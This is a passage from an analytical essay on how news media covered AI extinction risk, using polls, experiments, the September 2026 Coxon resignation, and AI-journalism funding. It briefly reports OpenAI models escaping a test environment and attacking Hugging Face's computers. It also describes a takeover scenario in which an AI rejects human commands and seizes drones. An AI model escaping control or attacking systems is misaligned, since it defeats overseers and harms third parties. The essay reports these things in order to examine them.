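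These experiments do not test the complaint as it applies to institutions. A survey respondent can rate both dangers as serious, but an editor who assigns a reporter to a resignation at Anthropic has one fewer to investigate data centres, and a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

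The content analyses offer a partial answer for newspapers. In the 27-country study, articles on AI's effects on jobs, elections and other parts of society outnumbered those on existential risk by seven to one. Extinction had clearly not pushed present harms out of the news by October 2024, although we can't tell from these counts what editors would have printed otherwise. Lennard makes a different charge, about how executives escape scrutiny. Testing it would require evidence about what lawmakers and regulators dropped when the executives began to talk about extinction.

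### Awareness without action

The same experiments help to test safety advocates' hope that more coverage will alert the public. Reading five headlines can evidently raise people's estimate of the danger by about a quarter of a point. Hoes and Gilardi measured this within a single survey, so the effect may not last, and somebody who reads one such story among the day's other news would presumably react less.

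A higher rating of the risk also doesn't mean that people will act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to their own lives. They argue that messages about job loss, damaged relationships or mental health raised concern more than warnings of extinction did. Because the study looked for what persuades people, its findings are advice for campaigners, not a standard for reporters. They do suggest that present harms can hold the public's attention even alongside warnings of extinction.

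### What the polls show

Opinion polls can track views over the years of coverage, which experiments lasting minutes cannot, but only if the polls being compared ask the same question. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53% in September of that year. The difference need not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the questions differed. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and reported no such middle answer.

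On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults the most direct question, how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) asked another 1,989 the same question that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used matching wording. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a broader question about the growing use of AI in daily life.

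| Answer | Share of American adults, by date |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, YouGov, MarketingProfs) | 46% (3 April 2023); 43% (20 November 2023); 36% (27 November to 3 December 2024) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022); 52% (July–August 2023); 51% (August 2024); 50% (June 2025); 52% (June 2026) |
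| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023); 31% (2025); 39% (2026) |

Concern about extinction fell slightly between April and November 2023, even though the Center for AI Safety's statement was widely reported in that period. If extinction stories frightened the public, concern should have risen. However, the April survey came days after the open letter calling for a pause and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, so it may already have reflected some of the alarm. The decline to 36% by the end of 2024 fits the common impression that the alarm died down that year.

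General unease about AI rose 14 points in Pew's polls between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, then hardly moved for three years. Extinction coverage grew rapidly during the rise, but so did the use of ChatGPT and the number of stories about cheating, scams and lost jobs, and the polls cannot separate their effects. Concern was also steady in YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), which let people choose words for their feelings about advances in AI. In both March 2025 and the survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026, 47% chose "concerned".

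Familiarity with AI does not seem to calm people. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, concern reached 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. These are correlations as well, but they are some evidence against the idea that only people who know AI from frightening news stories are afraid of it. In the 2023 poll, only 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons.

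The largest change since then has been a political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If coverage simply scared its audience, concern should have risen in both groups. Right-leaning outlets had, if anything, mentioned existential risk in a larger share of their articles on AI's harms than left-leaning ones, at least until October 2024. The split looks more like people following political leaders they trust, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings, but YouGov's figures alone can't confirm this.

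Several pollsters asked about AI risk during the September 2026 wave. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September and asked how great a risk there is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Majorities of both Harris voters (70%) and Trump voters (60%) saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll, released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

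These figures are much higher than YouGov's from 2023, but they don't show an equally large rise in concern. It is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than to worry that it will end the human race, and Public First offered "moderate" as an answer.

Measuring the effect of the wave of coverage that began on 8 September requires a question asked both before and after that date. Quinnipiac has one, though it isn't about extinction. In its later poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed" from the survey released on 30 March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). So general opinion of AI barely changed over six months that ended with the most intense extinction coverage to date.

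YouGov reported more change in opinion. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. Either rise could have begun earlier in the year, as could the increase among liberals, which YouGov measured over three years. In early 2026, Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%, that "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race.

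The September polls also bear on the two complaints about the industry's motives. Even after weeks of stories about rogue machines, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. As for criti-hype, about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. If the warnings are advertising, they have not made the public enthusiastic about AI. 48% of Politico's respondents wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Lennard raises the possibility that the hype is meant for investors instead, though she notes that AI shares had fallen during the warnings.

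## Case reports: the September 2026 wave of coverage, and who pays for AI journalism

The largest wave of extinction coverage so far began on the evening of 8 September 2026, too late for any of the content analyses to include. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The announcement was at least partly planned, since he had already given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

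This resignation stood out because a senior colleague who was staying publicly agreed with its warning. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quoted his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive".

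Coxon spent Wednesday giving interviews. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He also appeared on Fox News and, that night, on CNN, Zeteo reported.

By then, members of Congress from both parties were voicing alarm. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* quoted Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Not all of this began with Coxon, since Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before, according to TheWrap. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had meanwhile won the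 Group of 20's support for lighter regulation. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that many politicians were calling for rules but agreed on little about what those rules should be.

### Why this warning spread

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in Fortune, compared Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with two similar ones. Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg's colleague Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put Coxon's total above 150 million by 10 September. These figures show how often a post appeared on screens, not how many people saw it or how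 much press coverage it received, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

One of Lichtenberg's two explanations is that the public had turned against the AI industry over data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Polls by several organizations found that most Americans came to oppose data centers in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. Anyone already angry with AI companies over a power bill had a reason to share an insider's accusation that the companies were reckless.

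His other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People judge a claim partly by how easily it comes to mind. When many people repeat it, it seems more plausible, so more people repeat it. A cascade can start from something trivial, such as which large accounts happened to share a post early. It can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he is right or wrong.

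The two explanations are compatible, but neither is complete. Anger about electricity doesn't explain why people shared a warning about extinction, and a cascade explains how a post grows better than it explains why this one started to spread. Coxon told WIRED that the timing mattered because of escapes like the one over the summer, when OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His message was also simpler than Sharma's, which ran to two pages with footnotes, according to Tech Brew (2026), and was only partly about AI. Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, attributed the spread to a primed audience and the fact that "fear sells". With only one case of this size, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

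### What the first stories told readers

To decide how seriously to take Coxon, readers needed to know how long he had worked at Anthropic, what evidence he offered, what a 10% chance of extinction means, and who disagreed. The table compares eight early items on these points, including the Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The eight are not a representative sample, and Forlini's is a commentary.

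| Item | Short stay at Anthropic | Evidence he offered | Meaning of the 10% | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani (AP) | No | No | Figure left out | None |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | No | No | Not explained | None on extinction |
| Nolan (Fortune) | No | No | Compared with a survey | None |
| PBS News Hour | Yes | In part | Explained | David Sacks, paraphrased |
| Axios, on his shares | Yes | Yes | Figure left out | None |
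| Axios, on the extinction debate | No | No | Explained | Unnamed |
| Gizmodo | Yes | Yes | Figure left out | Taylor Lorenz |
| Forlini (Fortune) | No | Yes | Not explained | Lorenz, Ian Krietzberg |

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Three of the first-day stories left this out and, like Coxon himself, gave only his combined three years at the two companies. The technology writer Karl Bode, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), joked that four months was barely long enough to learn the lunch menu. The short stay does limit what Coxon could have seen of Anthropic's conduct, but it matters less to his claim about what AI researchers believe, which Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers confirmed.

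That claim about belief was the best supported part of his post, since it is much easier to show that insiders are frightened than that their fear is justified. Some coverage blurred it. The headline on Forlini's article attributed to him the claim that AI "could kill us all by 2030" and did not mention the people who believe it. Coxon offered almost no evidence of misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and feared only that competition would lead it to do so. Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed no private information about them. Forlini wanted emails, named projects and proposals for legislation, but she still thought the warning was valuable because it might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

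The complaint that AI warnings lack specifics continued after the September wave. In December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) wrote in the Irish Times article *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* that the people giving warnings never seem able to name a project or company to shut down. Her criticism fit the latest warning poorly, because technology companies were asking for something quite specific, a switch to post-quantum cryptography.

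Bode goes further and says Coxon and others gave "zero evidence" that software was about to become sentient and kill everyone. But Coxon told CNN that he was afraid of AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not of what today's models can do. AI wouldn't need to be conscious for that to happen. Bode makes the same mistake as the reporter who asked about self-awareness at the 2023 White House briefing, though he does so to dismiss the risk.

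The 10% figure needed the most explanation, but news reports seldom explained it. It is one researcher's degree of belief about an event that has never happened, so it can't be calculated from past cases. Axios explained that people inside a lab may use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while nobody outside would board a plane with those odds. On PBS News Hour, Ramkumar described the scenario people have in mind, in which an AI trains itself to become more powerful, learns to reject human commands, gains control of drones or robots, and decides that it doesn't need humans to reach its objectives.

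Even the PBS segment, the most informative of the broadcasts and news reports here, misattributed the figure. The presenter credited it to Coxon, and Ramkumar paraphrased it as what "we think" at Anthropic, although Hubinger had written "I personally think". The deadlines also differ, since Coxon wrote about the end of this decade and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Nolan compared the figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The comparison is useful, but she mentions no deadline for the survey's figures, so they aren't as close to Hubinger's as they look.

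None of the eight items quoted a scientist who thinks extinction unlikely. Lorenz and Krietzberg, who objected to Coxon's vagueness, are journalists. A sceptic would not have been hard to find, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in April that most AI experts reject talk of imminent danger. Its September story left this out. Outside academics appeared within a week or so. On 15 September the Irish Examiner published Devlin (2026), *Could AI really kill off humanity within the decade?*, in which Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, explained what lay behind the Anthropic researchers' claims. A week later Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, still found that media coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers".

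Émile Torres wants reporters to look into what their sources believe as well as what they know. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, argues that most journalists don't recognize the ideology behind both the extinction warnings and the race to build superintelligence. Torres calls it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and describes its aim as a civilization of posthuman beings spread across the universe. Torres belonged to the movement for ten years and expects humans to die out even if the companies build exactly the superintelligence they want. Torres offers good practical advice, which is that a reporter can ask anyone who warns of extinction what a good outcome would look like and whether it includes humans. But a researcher who moves in these circles may not hold all seven sets of beliefs, so a reporter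 can't infer the answer from the label.

### Whether the alarm is advertising

Vinsel applied the term "criti-hype" to an industry's critics, but writers on AI have extended it to the companies' own warnings, arguing that a product seems very valuable if people believe it could end the world. Some people read the 2023 extinction statement this way because its signatories included people from the industry. New Lines Magazine published a version of the argument that year under a title calling AI hype and panic two sides of the same coin.

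Anthropic faced the charge well before Coxon resigned. In June 2026, the month it filed confidentially to go public, the company was promoting a report about AI that could design its own successors. Many readers took the report as a call for a worldwide pause. The writer Cal Newport, quoted on the blog Observational Epidemiology (2026), pointed out that Anthropic wanted to slow down only "if it were possible", and expected to carry on as long as less cautious rivals did. He called this "doom trolling". Mark O'Connell made the financial argument most directly in September, when Anthropic's expected valuation was close to $2 trillion. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), he wrote that apocalyptic ideas serve the sector's "abysmal hunger for investment capital".

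If the warnings are advertising, they should come from people who profit by them, appear when a company needs money, and avoid demands that would seriously hurt its business. Some of the September story fits. The share sale was weeks away, and Coxon's promise of systems that can "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" could serve as advertising. Newport's reading of the June report fits too, since a pause that depends on every competitor does not hurt Anthropic's business for now.

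Coxon's conduct fits badly with the view that the warnings are industry marketing. He gave up his Anthropic shares, although he kept some in OpenAI, and he urged other researchers to demand different conditions before doing the work. The head of alignment science admitted that the company has no plan for controlling its future product, which is also a strange thing to tell investors. The industry also did not behave as if such a campaign was working. Axios described the laboratories as "in full panic" over public hostility, and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November election. The week before Coxon resigned, Sam Altman complained to Bloomberg Television that the industry had done a "terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits.

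People who believe the theory can fit most of this evidence into it. Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's reply as a public relations disaster and others saw it as calculated fear marketing. If a statement counts as marketing whether it helps or hurts the company, no evidence could count against the theory. The theory is more useful for questioning a particular statement, such as the June report, than for explaining the whole wave, because employees, executives, politicians and reporters had different interests.

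A warning may still be true even if the person giving it is proven to have a profit motive. A locksmith profits from fear of burglars whether or not burglaries are common. Reporters should mention the share sale, then examine the warning as they would if nobody stood to gain from it.

### Who pays the reporters

Money from interested parties also reaches newsrooms directly. In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofit groups that had criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor, revealed that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story. The NBC reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure. It should have told readers about this funding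 from the start, but Tani mentions no factual error in the story, which was about a company's legal tactics, not extinction.

Tarbell trains its fellows for three months and places them in a newsroom for nine, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. It pays their salaries. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million in donations to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026. About 89% came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz signed the 2023 extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute, whose donation caused the trouble at NBC, gave $150,000, less than 1%.

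The center says that its donors have no control over its work and that it has no control over its fellows' stories. Tani found no breach of this, and he credited the fellows with real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he advised editors to "think twice" about hosting journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view on the subject when trust in the media is at a record low. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

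In October 2026 Tarbell pledged to give newsrooms and other reporting projects $10 million by the end of 2027, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Its earlier grants had totaled about $400,000 over four years, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. The first grants from the new money were $250,000 to an NPR reporting team and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR. Roose's conversation with Bing helped turn coverage toward extinction in 2023. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists the center's priorities, which include scrutiny of AI companies, lobbying, labor markets and AI's "transformative potential" but do not name extinction.

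AI companies spend similar amounts on journalism. In 2023 OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its products. It added $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, this July, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft together put $10 million into a fellowship program at the Lenfest Institute, half in cash and half in credits, as TheWrap's *OpenAI and Microsoft Put $10 Million Into Local News Fellowship* reported. OpenAI committed another $10 million on its own this September, while Microsoft had not decided whether to renew, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

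This money mostly buys engineers and software. Lenfest's fellows build tools such as a chatbot for searching a newspaper's archive, while Tarbell's write articles about AI, so Tarbell affects what readers see more directly. But a newsroom that relies on a company's credits may hesitate to offend it. The Philadelphia Inquirer is in the Lenfest program, and OpenAI has helped pay for Axios to expand into new cities. Axios disclosed this funding in its July article on the grants and said it has editorial independence. The three Axios articles on the Coxon affair discussed here include no such disclosure, although all concern OpenAI.

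None of this shows that money has changed a story. The only review of the content seems to be in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows. It gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who write about the same things. Most of its examples were present harms (deepfakes, self-harm, cheating, bigotry and energy use), so it gives little sign that donors increased coverage of extinction risk. The evidence in Tarbell's favor is also weak. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote on Manifund that its fellows ask better questions and make fewer factual errors than most journalists who interview him, but he was recommending a donation at the time.

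The most likely effect of a fellowship is more stories about AI. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, so outside money may support AI reporting that a newsroom would not fund itself. To test for slant, researchers could compare fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desk and those of applicants whom Tarbell turned down. Coders who don't know who wrote each article would count how often it mentions extinction and record whom it quotes. For OpenAI's grants, researchers could compare how recipients and unsuccessful applicants covered the company before and after the money arrived. Nobody appears to have published either study.
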